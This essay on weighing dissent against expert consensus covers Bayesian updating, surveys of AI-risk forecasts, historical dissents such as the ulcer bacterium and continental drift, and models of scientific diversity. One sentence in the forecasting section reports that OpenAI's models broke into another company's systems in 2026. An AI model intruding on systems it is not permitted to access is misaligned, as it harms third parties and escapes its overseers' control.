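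Anyone with an opinion should expect good evidence to favour it. Cranks are as confident as pioneers that they will be vindicated, so this confidence is almost no evidence that they are right. The nurse's forecast is better evidence because it is based on patients the toxicologists haven't heard about.

A dissenter can be misled even by a record of expert opinion moving her way. Suppose well-calibrated experts are 90% sure of each of 20 claims, and 18 turn out to be true. A dissenter who is 99% sure of all 20 will see opinion move towards her 18 times. But each success favours her probabilities over the experts' by a factor of only 1.1, while each of the two failures favours the experts' by a factor of 10. Overall, the results favour the experts' probabilities by a factor of about 18.

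### Drift without new evidence

Deferring to a later belief makes sense only if good evidence will produce it. Briggs collects cases in which it won't. In one, a person knows she is about to take a drug that will make her 99% sure she can fly by flapping her arms. In another, an agnostic expects that she would probably come to believe in God if she joined a doctoral programme whose professors all think people may choose what to believe. Neither prediction is evidence for the later belief. Van Fraassen (1995) answered critics who raised similar cases, most of them like that of Ulysses, who knew the Sirens' song would disturb his judgement. Briggs concludes that the principle holds exactly only for someone who is certain she will respond correctly to true evidence, and approximately for someone who is nearly certain.

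Opinion in a field can also change without new evidence. Suppose 20% of a field's 1,000 members accept a theory. Over ten years, 300 members retire, 20% of whom accept the theory, and 300 newcomers replace them, 80% of whom joined because they already accepted it. Acceptance rises to 38% without anyone changing their mind.

An outsider can look for signs of what is moving opinion.

| Cause | Likely signs |
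|---|---|
| New evidence | People who have studied the question most change their minds, including former sceptics, and can say what persuaded them. |
| Recruitment | The field's average changes, but people who answer the same question twice give similar answers. |
| Fashion | People who know little about the question move as much as specialists do, and may soon move back. |
| Pressure | Public statements change more than anonymous answers. |

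These signs are imperfect, since specialists follow fashions too. A dissenter can make her forecast more informative by naming a date and an observation in advance. The nurse could write down how many cases of liver damage she expects in the trial, and agree to move to 10% if there are no more than usual.

### Beckstead's rule and the persuasion check

Nick Beckstead's *Common sense as a prior* (2013) recommends a related rule, which is to believe what a broad coalition of trustworthy people would believe if they had your evidence and were trying to be accurate. The nurse would ask what sensible people would conclude if they had seen her patients, even if those people never hear about the patients. The rule therefore allows disagreement with what such people think now, as long as their own standards of reasoning would support it.

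Beckstead wants people to choose the coalition by signs of good judgement that most others would accept, such as success in a competitive field, because choosing those who merely impress you would bring in people with your own blind spots. As a rough guide, he suggests the top tenth of people with an Ivy League-equivalent education.

Beckstead recommends checking an unusual view by trying to persuade capable people of it. Winning an argument isn't enough. The world's cleverest creationist could out-argue a schoolchild who believes in evolution, but the child should hardly change her mind, because she knows that other people could out-argue her whichever side she took. If many capable people give the case a fair hearing and remain unconvinced, the dissenter has probably overrated it. Beckstead admits that the check works badly on subjects such as religion and politics, where people seldom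 try hard to be accurate. He also thinks his rule is weakest when a dissenter could gain a lot, would lose little by being wrong, and will soon find out whether the view is right.

In the comments, Yudkowsky accepted the coalition's opinion as a starting point but objected that much of the post treated it as a final verdict. He also worried that people would choose the coalition to suit the answer they wanted. If he consulted only physicists who accept the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, he would consider this sensible selection, but someone else would consider it cherry-picking. Beckstead replied that the example broke his rule, because most people wouldn't accept belief in many-worlds as a sign of trustworthiness. He added that people should choose their signs in advance. This answers the charge of cherry-picking well, though people could still disagree about which signs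 to use.

Another commenter, Wei Dai, pointed out that people with the relevant knowledge may have no reason to share it. An analyst expected one copy-protection system for Blu-ray discs to last ten years, and film studios trusted it, but someone broke it about a month after the first protected discs came out. Wei Dai suspected that most cryptographers privately thought such systems hopeless. Beckstead accepted that his rule could give the wrong answer in a case like this.

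Yudkowsky's last objection was that AI experts had little motivation to reason well about the dangers of AI. He doubted that they would suddenly become more careful as powerful AI approached. Some leading researchers did take the danger more seriously as AI improved, which counts partly against him, but many of the researchers surveyed in 2023 had still hardly thought about the subject.

### Carlsmith on becoming more worried

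Carlsmith noticed that many people became more worried about AI each time a better model appeared, even though they had expected better models. He asked readers to imagine being 80% sure that a future GPT-6 would be "scary smart". If they would then put the chance of doom at 50%, and otherwise at 10%, their figure should already be

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

Someone to whom GPT-6 still seems abstract may say 10% instead, then jump to 50% after seeing it. Carlsmith compares such people to recruits who know that trenches are unpleasant but feel it only when they get there.

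He thought he had made this mistake himself. In 2021 he put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and the chance that people would be able to build the relevant systems at 65%. Together, these estimates implied that once such systems were possible, he would be about 92% confident that things would go well. On reflection, he expected to be much more frightened than that, so he raised his estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

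Carlsmith's argument also applies to people who are waiting for a particular sign. Suppose someone says she will worry about AI when a leading scientific journal publishes the case for worrying. If she thinks there is a 10% chance of this happening, and it would raise her estimate of the risk to 1%, her current estimate should be at least 0.1%. Carlsmith makes a similar point about the philosopher David Thorstad, who had put the risk at one in five million. That estimate implies at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that Thorstad will ever see evidence that would justify raising it to 0.2%.

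Some people can think a risk is low and still expect to become more worried about it, without contradicting themselves. In an example Carlsmith takes from Katja Grace, a boat is drifting down a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. One waterfall in ten is deadly, so the passengers' risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, there will be a sign a mile downstream. The passengers will probably pass that spot without seeing a sign, and their estimate will rise to 10%. People who expect advanced AI to arrive, and think it will probably be safe, are in a similar position. But the missing sign justifies a rise of only two percentage points, not a jump to 50%.

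The argument depends on later reactions being more accurate than present ones. A person with a phobia of flying knows she will think a crash more likely once she is on the plane, but she shouldn't raise her estimate now because of that. Carlsmith trusts his future judgment about AI because he will have much more information by then. This is reasonable if new information causes the alarm, but seeing a powerful machine up close could also frighten people for no good reason.

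Carlsmith also warns against applying the mathematics too strictly to figures people have just made up. A person who is asked how likely it is that the next president will be a potato might say one in 10⁵⁰ and then one in 10⁴⁰, without having seen any evidence that would justify a ten-billion-fold increase. When an old estimate was careless, he thinks people should admit it and move to a better one.

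### How forecasts about AI have moved

All four AI Impacts surveys have asked researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio gives the dates by which the combined forecast put the chance of this at 50%.

| Survey | Date | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The forecast for automating every occupation also moved earlier, from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024. The 2023 survey repeated almost all the earlier questions, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so changes in wording can explain little of the 12-year jump between 2022 and 2023. But it also drew on more conferences and journals, so the best comparison would include only authors from the original two conferences. Adamczewski (2024), in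 *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that the dates depend on how analysts turn each person's answers into a curve and combine the curves.

The movement doesn't by itself show that the researchers reasoned badly, because the rule about averages applies to probabilities, not median dates. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 40% chance that such machines will arrive in 2035 and a 60% chance that they will arrive in 2100. Her median is 2100. Once she learns which is true, her median will be either 2035 or 2100, and the weighted average of those is 2074. She can therefore expect her median to move 26 years earlier without having made any mistake. A better check would track the probability of arrival by a fixed date, such as the 10% chance by 2027 reported in the 2023 survey.

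The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is better suited to studying changes of mind, because the institute questions an established group repeatedly. Its experts have already raised their forecasts of AI's impact. *Introducing LEAP* also describes a question that asks panelists to predict expert opinion. On average, they expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that the state of AI most closely matched a scenario of rapid progress. The institute first reported such answers as ordinary probabilities and corrected this after criticism. An expected share of experts differs from a probability, because everyone could agree that 23% of experts will hold a view while thinking the view almost certainly false.

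Estimates of the probability of catastrophe moved much less than forecast dates. The median probability stayed at 5% while the forecast date for machines that can do everything moved 14 years earlier. The median then doubled in the last survey, but this may reflect only a modest shift, since many people answer in round numbers and the mean rose by two percentage points. A coherent forecaster at 5% could have thought it up to 50% likely that her estimate would double, so the doubling is weak evidence that researchers had been ignoring information they could have foreseen.

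A newer poll does not support the assumption that worry would keep rising after the incidents of summer 2026. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that just over four in ten researchers in the small Cybernews poll of October 2026 gave at least a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century. In AI Impacts' last survey, 51% gave at least that chance to extinction or something comparable. The questions and samples differ too much for the comparison to show a fall.

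### Changes of mind among leading researchers

Geoffrey Hinton said in 2023 that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. Yoshua Bengio became much more worried after ChatGPT appeared. Both were prominent long before they became alarmed, so recruitment doesn't explain their changes of mind, but new evidence probably does. That evidence was mainly about how soon powerful AI would arrive, though, and it didn't change Yann LeCun's mind.

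More insiders have recently given high estimates of extinction risk in public. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. The interviews don't show that opinion has moved, because Palisade found people through its own contacts and safety staff are heavily overrepresented. Some participants may also have held these views for years and felt free to state them only after a former Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in protest in September 2026.

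### Whether the movement was foreseeable and will continue

Some of the change in experts' forecast dates was foreseeable. Carlsmith says that some people he knew took the steady improvement of AI models seriously years before ChatGPT, and acted on it. The experts' repeated underestimates of AI progress also suggest that many had failed to use trends they could have seen. It was much harder to foresee how estimates of danger would move, since they barely changed while the forecast dates moved earlier.

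Extrapolating from the surveys gives results too unstable to be useful. Between 2016 and 2024, the 50% date moved earlier by about 2.4 years per calendar year. If that continued, the 50% date would equal the current date in about 2030. At the pace between the last two surveys, that would happen in early 2028. Neither calculation uses any information about what AI can do. Researchers who have learned from their mistakes may already have allowed for further progress, in which case AI could next advance either faster or slower than they expect. On the forecasting site Metaculus, some median dates for general AI have moved later.

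Public opinion about the danger of AI has reversed at least once. *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo*, a Slovenian translation of Lovely's article for MIT Technology Review, describes how OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025 and put those who warn of catastrophe on the defensive. David Sacks, then President Trump's leading adviser on AI, said that their predictions had been wrong. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article from September 2026, reports that those warning of catastrophe had seemed to be losing the argument for most of two years, until OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems and fear of AI spread to the wider public. A forecast that extrapolated the mood of late 2025 would have been wrong within a year, and one based on the mood of September 2026 could be too.

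### How the four claims fare

Expert opinion has moved slightly towards the serious-risk claim, which most surveyed researchers already accepted. The claim has partly passed Beckstead's persuasion check: Hinton and Bengio came to accept it, but the median estimate of the sceptics in the 2023 debates barely moved after eight weeks. A supporter can reasonably expect sceptics' estimates to rise a little as powerful AI gets closer, as in the waterfall example, but this expectation justifies at most a small increase in the odds.

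The upward drift in expert estimates gives almost no support to the claim that doom is nearly certain. At the pace of the last two surveys, the mean estimate would take more than 40 years to reach 95%, and nothing suggests it would keep rising that long. The claim also scores badly on the persuasion check, because many capable people have studied the argument and still give far lower figures. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that the decisive evidence will come too late for experts to change their minds, but then they can't cite future expert opinion in their favour. Anyone who is 99% sure of doom must also think there is at most a 2% chance that new evidence will ever lower their estimate to 50%, which is a bold prediction when policy and safety research are changing so quickly.

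The claim that timelines are short gains the most from this test. Someone who predicted in 2022 that researchers' dates would move much earlier was right, and the people who know AI best were among those who moved. But the experts' past underestimates of progress have already raised the odds of this claim, and the surveys largely reflect the same surprises, so the shift adds little new evidence. A reader who expects another large move should name the abilities that will cause it. For example, Playtech reports that 26% of the researchers in the Cybernews poll think AI can already improve itself with little human help, and another 21% expect this within two years. If this has clearly not happened by late 2028, forecasters who expected it by then should move their dates later.

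The claim that AI risk is negligible is now further from expert opinion, because the median researcher has moved away from it. LeCun puts the risk below 0.01%, which implies that he also sees less than a 1% chance of ever encountering evidence that would justify a 1% estimate. Even if he is right that the alarm of 2026 is partly a fashion, he would have to be almost certain that no experiment, accident or argument in the coming decades will make a 1% risk look reasonable. That is very hard to justify while researchers' views are still changing.

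## Using the tests together on five historical dissents

Old disputes with known outcomes give a rough idea of which tests correct dissenters pass more often than mistaken ones. Experts eventually accepted two of the five dissents below, and the other three failed. The scores for each dissent use only what people knew at a fixed date.

### Two dissents that succeeded

In June 1984, Australian doctors Barry Marshall and Robin Warren reported in *The Lancet* that a newly discovered bacterium might be an important cause of peptic ulcers, which are sores in the stomach or just below it. Gastroenterologists blamed excess acid, and they had good reasons. People who produced more acid got more ulcers, and acid-reducing drugs healed them, though the ulcers often came back after treatment. Most doctors also thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in.

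*Ulcers and Bacteria I* (Thagard, 1997) reports that Marshall and Warren examined 100 patients and that all 13 with ulcers just below the stomach carried the bacterium. If 60% of the patients had carried it and it had nothing to do with ulcers, the chance of finding it in all 13 would have been 0.6¹³, or about 0.1%. The link was probably real, but the bacteria might have settled in tissue that was already damaged. In 1984, Marshall swallowed a culture of the bacteria and developed an inflamed stomach, but no ulcer.

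Treatment trials settled the question. In a trial published in 1988, ulcers returned within a year in 84% of the patients who still had the bacterium and in 21% of those who no longer had it. Critics suspected that bismuth, which many patients had taken along with an antibiotic, had healed the ulcers. In a 1993 Austrian trial without bismuth, ulcers returned in 85% of patients who took only an acid-reducing drug and in 2% of those who also took antibiotics. A panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics in 1994. That year, according to *Managing dangerous liaisons*, the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified the bacterium as a cause of cancer.

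The German meteorologist Alfred Wegener had to wait much longer. He proposed in 1912 that the continents were once a single landmass and had drifted apart. The date for scoring him is 1928, when his American critics published their objections in a volume of papers from a New York symposium. Oreskes, in *The Rejection of Continental Drift*, describes American earth scientists as united against the theory and Europeans as receptive to it much earlier. Historians disagree about what turned the Americans against it. *American Intransigence* (2007) treats the symposium as unimportant and attributes their opposition to a few powerful geologists, two of whom published coordinated attacks in 1932.

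Wegener pointed to similar rocks and fossils in Brazil and West Africa, and to traces of an ancient ice age in South America, Africa, India and Australia. If those lands had once lain together around the South Pole, a single ice sheet could explain the traces. His opponents explained the fossils by land bridges that had since sunk. He replied that continents are lighter than the rock beneath them, so a land bridge couldn't sink to the ocean floor. In 1923 the South African geologist Alexander du Toit went to South America to check the predicted matches and found strong support for them. But Wegener also estimated that Greenland was moving away from Europe by about two metres a year, roughly a hundred times too fast, and the forces he suggested were much too weak to move continents.

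In the 1950s geophysicists measured the magnetism of old rocks on several continents, and the results fitted Wegener's theory. Evidence from the sea floor convinced most of the remaining sceptics in the 1960s. According to Science News' *50 years ago, continental drift began to gain acceptance*, geologists were still split in April 1967 over whether the evidence amounted to proof.

### Three dissents that failed

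On 23 March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature. They had used a palladium electrode to pass an electric current through heavy water, which contains a heavy form of hydrogen, and had measured more heat than they thought chemistry could explain. But when heavy hydrogen nuclei fuse, about half the reactions release a neutron. One watt of heat from fusion should therefore have come with about a trillion neutrons a second, enough to kill anyone who stood beside the apparatus for an hour. Fleischmann and Pons reported millions of times fewer. Laboratories around the world tried to repeat the experiment, and the most careful ones found neither the heat nor the neutrons. In November a US Department of Energy panel concluded that the evidence was unconvincing.

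In March 1987 Peter Duesberg, a virologist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that HIV does not cause AIDS. Nearly all AIDS researchers had accepted since about 1984 that it does. Duesberg objected that the virus seemed to infect very few of the immune cells that AIDS patients lose, and that people fell ill only years after infection. He later blamed drug use. Researchers in Vancouver followed 715 gay men for a median of more than eight years. All 136 who developed AIDS already had HIV. None of the uninfected men developed AIDS, although many of them used drugs too. From 1996, combinations of drugs that suppress HIV sharply reduced deaths from AIDS.

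Linus Pauling made his most influential claim about vitamin C and cancer in October 1976. He and the Scottish surgeon Ewan Cameron reported that 100 dying cancer patients who took about 10 grams a day had lived more than four times as long as 1,000 similar patients in the same hospital's records. Most cancer specialists doubted it, because Cameron had chosen which patients to treat and might have picked healthier ones. The Mayo Clinic's randomised trials, published in 1979 and 1985, found no benefit. Pauling objected that patients in the first trial had already had chemotherapy and that those in the second had stopped taking the vitamin too soon. The Mayo doctors used only oral doses, and injections produce much higher levels in the blood, but no large trial of either method has shown anything close to a fourfold gain in survival.

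### How the five cases score

Each row of the table describes something that should make a dissenter more likely to be right. Feedback has two rows because a dissenter can benefit when experts get little feedback or when her own claim has survived a check.

| | Ulcers, 1984 | Continental drift, 1928 | Cold fusion, 1989 | HIV, 1987 | Vitamin C, 1976 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts hadn't examined the question | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
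| No field was responsible for it | No | No | No | No | No |
| The dissenter gave a specific account of the error | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Nobody would gain by correcting it | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Experts got little feedback on it | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
| Independent checks supported the claim | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| The dissent was narrow | Yes | No | No | Partly | Yes |
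| The dissenter had a strong record | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Specialists were moving towards the claim | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |

Adding up the rows is a poor way to choose whom to believe. If "yes" counts as one point and "partly" as half a point, Wegener and Pauling tie on 4½, while Marshall and Warren get 5½, Duesberg 3½, and Fleischmann and Pons 1½.

The row for personal records is the most surprising, because Pauling and Duesberg, who were wrong, had stronger records than Marshall, who was right. Pauling had won two Nobel Prizes, and Duesberg was a leading authority on the family of viruses to which HIV belongs, while Marshall had begun training in gastroenterology only in 1981. These scores reflect general achievement, since nobody has counted how often each man had been right when he disagreed with experts.

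A good record could still count in a dissenter's favour. Suppose that 1,000 unknown researchers and 100 famous ones dissent, and that 1% of the unknown ones and 5% of the famous ones are right. That makes 10 unknown dissenters and 5 famous ones who are right. If historians remember everyone who was right but only the famous people who were wrong, all the unknown dissenters in their books were right and 95% of the famous ones were wrong. Fame would look like a bad sign even though famous dissenters were five times as likely to be right.

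Pauling also does better than Marshall and Warren on the test of whether experts had examined the question. Nobody had tested large doses of vitamin C on cancer patients in a randomised trial, whereas doctors had considered bacteria as a cause of ulcers decades before 1984. In the usual account, doctors gave up the idea because of a 1954 study by Eddy Palmer, a prominent gastroenterologist. He looked for bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people and found none, but his method was unsuitable for detecting spiral bacteria like those Marshall and Warren found.

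*Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) surveys the English-language literature of the decade before Palmer's paper and finds that researchers had mostly abandoned the bacterial hypothesis already. Some had blamed the wrong microbes, and others couldn't repeat their results. Meanwhile, treatments that reduced acid seemed to work. Gastroenterologists in 1984 were therefore relying on earlier research that had examined the general idea but missed the right bacterium.

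Wegener is the clearest exception to the rule that narrow dissents do better. Hughes (2001), in *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)*, quotes an American scientist who complained that accepting his theory would mean having to "forget everything we have learned in the last 70 years". Wegener rejected a great deal, but his opponents' mistakes came from one belief, that continents don't move. Pauling's dissent and Marshall and Warren's were both narrow.

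Duesberg passes the test of giving a specific account of the experts' error, because his objection about the number of infected cells was detailed and could be checked. A specific account makes a claim easier to refute, but a dissenter can give one and still be wrong, as Duesberg was.

Pauling's defenders could say that no drug company would pay to test a vitamin it couldn't patent, and Marshall's could say the same about cheap antibiotics. Incentives count against only Fleischmann and Pons, because any laboratory that confirmed cold fusion would have become famous, and many laboratories tried to confirm it.

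### Which tests separate the winners from the losers

In three rows, both successful dissents score higher than all three failures. Experts had little feedback on the cause of ulcers or the movement of continents. Other laboratories were finding Marshall and Warren's bacteria, and du Toit had confirmed many of Wegener's geological matches, so part of each claim had independent support. Some specialists were also changing their minds. Thagard recounts that Martin Blaser, an expert on infectious diseases, thought Marshall was a madman when he heard him speak in 1983 but later became a leading researcher on the bacterium.

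Changes of mind can be easy to miss from inside the field that is wrong. Microbiologists accepted Marshall and Warren's work sooner than gastroenterologists, who already had an explanation for ulcers. Wegener found more support in Europe and South Africa than in the United States. According to NCSE's *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2*, few North American geologists studied the Southern Hemisphere, where the traces of the ancient ice age lay. A dissenter should therefore look for changes of mind among everyone who knows part of the evidence, including people in neighbouring fields.

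This result is weak because it rests on only five cases. Even a useless test has up to a 1 in 10 chance of ranking the two winners above all three losers, since there are ten ways to choose two cases out of five. With nine rows, one such success could easily happen by chance. Three successes are stronger evidence, but these three rows overlap, because specialists often change their minds when a check succeeds.

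The scores also depend on hindsight. Someone in 1928 could reasonably have given Wegener's impossibly high estimate of Greenland's drift speed more weight than du Toit's matching rocks, and scored him "no" on independent checks. With that one change, the row would no longer separate the winners from the losers. A scorer in 1984 might have marked Marshall down for his manner. Walter Peterson, one of the sceptical gastroenterologists, told Good Morning America that Marshall called him and his colleagues the "Acid Mafia" and came across as a zealot.

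All five dissents are famous, and forgotten ones may look quite different. Science-Based Medicine describes John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor who may have discovered that an infection causes ulcers more than 25 years before Marshall and Warren did. He was apparently right, but few people remember him. Among forgotten dissenters, far more were probably wrong than right, but nobody has counted either group.

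### What a fair study would need

A fair study would begin with dissents that researchers chose without knowing how they ended. For example, they could take every article in several leading journals in 1980 that contradicted the textbooks of the time. Scorers would apply the tests using only documents from that year, and a third group would decide, 40 years later, who had been right. The scorers could not know the outcomes, so most of the disputes would have to be obscure. The study would also have to be large, because if 2% of dissents are correct, 1,500 of them would include only about 30 correct ones. If 60% of those 30 passed a test, the margin of error would be about 18 percentage points.

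Nobody appears to have done such a study. *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, checks the first ten names on a popular list of scientists who were supposedly ridiculed by colleagues and later proved right. Only about a third fit the description. Most of the others had powerful supporters, faced doubt only briefly, or weren't ridiculed. The post estimates that experts took perhaps ten years on average to accept the correct ideas, and very rarely as long as thirty. By that standard, Marshall was typical and Wegener was exceptionally unlucky. But the list includes only dissenters thought to have been right, so it can't show how often mistaken ones pass a test.

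The replication projects are closer in design, because researchers forecast the results before anyone knew them, and were mostly right. But each forecast was about a single finding, and judging a challenge to a whole field's opinion may be harder.

### Combining tests that overlap

If tests are independent, a dissenter can multiply their likelihood ratios. Suppose she passes five tests with a ratio of 3 each. Together they give

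3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243

If 2% of such dissents are right, the prior odds are 1 to 49. If each of the five tests independently multiplies the odds by 3, passing all five raises them to 243 to 49, a probability of 83%. But if the tests mostly repeat one another, and passing all five multiplies the odds by only 6, they rise to 6 to 49, a probability of 11%. In that case, passing any one test triples the odds, and passing the other four as well only doubles them further.

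In the ulcer case, it is easy to count one fact three times. Palmer's method couldn't detect the right kind of bacteria, which suggests that the experts hadn't properly examined the question, explains specifically how they went wrong, and shows that they weren't getting useful feedback. Scoring this fact under all three tests and multiplying the ratios would treat it as three independent pieces of evidence.

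The correct method is to judge each new result in the light of the earlier ones. For two tests, A and B, the joint likelihood ratio is

[P(A | right) / P(A | wrong)] × [P(B | A, right) / P(B | A, wrong)]

Consider two tests: whether an independent check succeeds and whether specialists change their minds. Suppose that correct dissenters pass each test 60% of the time and mistaken ones 10% of the time, so that passing either test alone multiplies the odds that a dissenter is right by 6. Once a check has succeeded, however, specialists may change their minds in 90% of the cases where the dissenter is right and 60% of those where she is wrong. The second test then multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and the two together multiply them by 9. This raises a 2% prior probability that she is right to 16%. Treating the tests as independent would multiply the odds by 36 and give a probability of 42%.

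A dissenter can make a rough allowance for overlap by asking how surprising each new result would be if the experts were right, given everything she has already counted. Three overlaps are especially common:

- **Reasons to trust the experts less.** A question that no field is responsible for is usually one that few experts have examined and that gives them little feedback.
- **Explanations of the error.** Bad incentives are often part of the account of why experts are wrong, so they shouldn't count again as a separate test.
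- **Evidence for the claim.** A successful check can change specialists' minds, and it may also be the dissenter's only impressive prediction.

The prior odds should already reflect how much of a field the dissent rejects, so this shouldn't also count as a test result. The dissenter's track record overlaps less with the other tests, as long as it excludes the present dispute.

A dissenter should also count the tests she fails. If correct dissenters pass each test 60% of the time and mistaken ones 20%, passing a test triples the odds that she is right and failing one halves them. Even if the tests are independent, three passes and two failures multiply the odds by 27/4, or about 7, rather than the 27 she would get by counting only the passes.

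### Which tests to apply first

Since most dissents are wrong, the best tests to start with are cheap ones that a wrong claim often fails. Suppose a quick check would catch 70% of wrong claims but only 5% of correct ones. With a 2% prior, it would end the inquiry about 69% of the time, and a claim that failed it would have only about a 0.15% chance of being right. A dissenter could reasonably work in this order:

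1. **Find out what experts think.** This may take an hour, and it often ends the matter. The author of *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus* once believed he was defying scientists by worrying about unreliable research, then found a poll in which 90% of them agreed that there was a crisis.
2. **Ask what else would have to be false.** This can expose a fatal objection. Anyone who knew the basic physics could have worked out how many neutrons were missing from cold fusion in a few minutes.
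3. **Look for a direct check of the claim.** Someone may already have done one. If not, a small trial or a search of old data may be affordable.
4. **Write down where the experts went wrong, and when they last looked.** The explanation should lead to a prediction that she hasn't yet checked.
5. **Show the case to specialists, including some in neighbouring fields.** This takes longer, but they may know about a check she missed.
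6. **Consider incentives, the experts' feedback and personal records.** These take judgement, are easy to bend towards the answer she wants, and usually say less about the claim than a direct check does.

Direct checks come early because they test the claim itself. Lack of feedback comes late, even though it separated the five cases, because it mainly shows how little anyone knows. If no direct check is practical, the dissenter must rely on the later steps, and her probability should usually stay close to the prior.

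## Deciding what a dissent permits you to do

After taking the specialists' opinion into account, the man who worries about a drug thinks there is a 22% chance that it damages the liver. He can't honestly say that it does, but he may still have good reason to ask a hospital to search its records. How sure he needs to be depends on what he wants to do and who would be harmed if he were wrong.

Suppose an action does an amount of good G if his claim is true and an amount of harm L if it is false. With a probability p that the claim is true, the action does more good than harm on average when

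p × G > (1 − p) × L, which means p > L / (G + L)

The table applies this to three things he could do, with invented figures.

| Action | Good if the drug is harmful | Harm if it is safe | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a hospital to search its records | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| Switch to a similar drug himself | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Persuade every patient to stop taking the drug | 1,000 | 2,000 | 67% |

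At 22% he should do the first two but not the third, because many patients would lose a drug that probably helps them. His probability should stay at 22% however much is at stake, and he would need to be well above 50% before telling people that the drug is harmful.

As Miller reports in his survey of consensus and dissent, the philosopher Kirstin Borgerson suggests that companies would also have less reason to manufacture uncertainty if people distinguished the certainty needed for action from the certainty needed for knowledge. A government could then restrict smoking in public places while scientists were still arguing about the exact risk, which would make it harder to delay action by spreading doubt.

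### Why a field needs people working on unlikely ideas

In 1990 the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that scientists often do best as a group by dividing their work among rival theories, even when they agree on which theory is most likely to be true. Suppose ten teams want to cure a disease, and all of them think theory A is 80% likely to be right and theory B 20%. If A is right, ten teams working on it will find a cure 90% of the time, and nine teams 89% of the time. If B is right, even one team working on it will succeed 40% of the time. With all ten teams on A, the chance of a cure is 72%. If one team moves to B, the chance becomes

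0.8 × 89% + 0.2 × 40% = 79%

The team that moves is pursuing a theory it thinks is probably false, and it may also have a selfish reason to do so. If every team on the successful theory is equally likely to get the credit, the team has a 7.2% chance of getting credit if it stays with A and an 8% chance if it moves to B. A team that only wanted to work on the theory most likely to be true would stay with A. The lecture slides *Network Models in Philosophy of Science* (2013) summarise Kitcher's conclusion that scientists who seek fame may produce more successful science than those who seek only the truth.

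Another philosopher, Kevin Zollman, used computer models to study how a field can avoid dropping a good theory too soon. In the simplest version, doctors choose between an old drug that works 50% of the time and a new one that works 50.1% of the time, but they don't know whether the new one is better or worse. In each round, every doctor gives 1,000 patients the drug she thinks is better. She updates her opinion by Bayes's rule, using her own results and those of the doctors she is in touch with. Nobody learns more about the new drug unless someone prescribes it. If its early results are unlucky and every doctor hears about them, all the doctors may go back to the old drug and never discover their mistake.

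Zollman found that doctors who each heard from only two others took longer to agree than doctors who all heard from one another, but agreed on the better drug more often. In a 2010 paper he showed that stubbornness could help in the same way, because doctors with strong initial opinions kept testing a drug after a few bad results. But doctors who were both stubborn and poorly connected often failed to agree at all. He concluded that a field needs temporary diversity that lasts long enough to give each theory a fair trial.

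*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor 2017) reran the simulations with a wider range of values and found that the benefit of poor communication depends on the model's settings. With ten doctors, the benefit was less than two percentage points when the new drug worked 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%. Misleading results are much rarer when the drugs differ more. A drug that works 50.1% of the time will help fewer than half of the patients in about 46% of 1,000-patient trials, compared with about 5% for a drug that works 52.5% of the time.

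Larger groups also gained little. With 100 doctors and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group settled on the better drug 99.1% of the time, in about 20 rounds on average. The poorly connected group always settled on it but took nearly 2,000 rounds.

Few fields would accept such a delay for so small a gain. Rosenstock and colleagues found that the need for temporary diversity was more robust, holding in all the models they discussed. A field can preserve this diversity without hiding results, by having some researchers keep testing the less popular theory or by requiring more data before anyone abandons a theory. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* likewise argues that many things, including individual inertia and noisy communication, help teams by keeping their solutions diverse for longer.

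Zollman's historical example was Eddy Palmer's misleading study of stomach ulcers. Most researchers had dropped the bacterial theory before the study appeared, so Radomski and colleagues conclude that the case doesn't show harm from too much communication. Palmer had even cited a paper that warned about his staining method, so the field had the information it needed, but hardly anyone was still interested enough in bacteria to use it. Radomski and colleagues also doubt that better examples will be easy to find.

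A dissenter can use this argument without exaggerating her confidence. A group can gain when one member tests an idea she thinks only 10% likely, just as it gains when members report their own impressions. But the argument gets weaker as more people join her, and it is no reason to think the idea is true.

### When anyone in a group can act alone

Differences of opinion are more dangerous when any one person can act for everybody. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine scientists who accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most think publishing the discovery is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. They call this the unilateralist's curse. Even if everyone means well, the person who acts will tend to be the one who most overestimates the benefits.

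Suppose an action would be harmful, N people could each take it alone, and each has an independent probability p of wrongly judging it to be beneficial. The chance that at least one of them acts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

For ten people who each err 5% of the time, this is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. For 50 people it is 92%.

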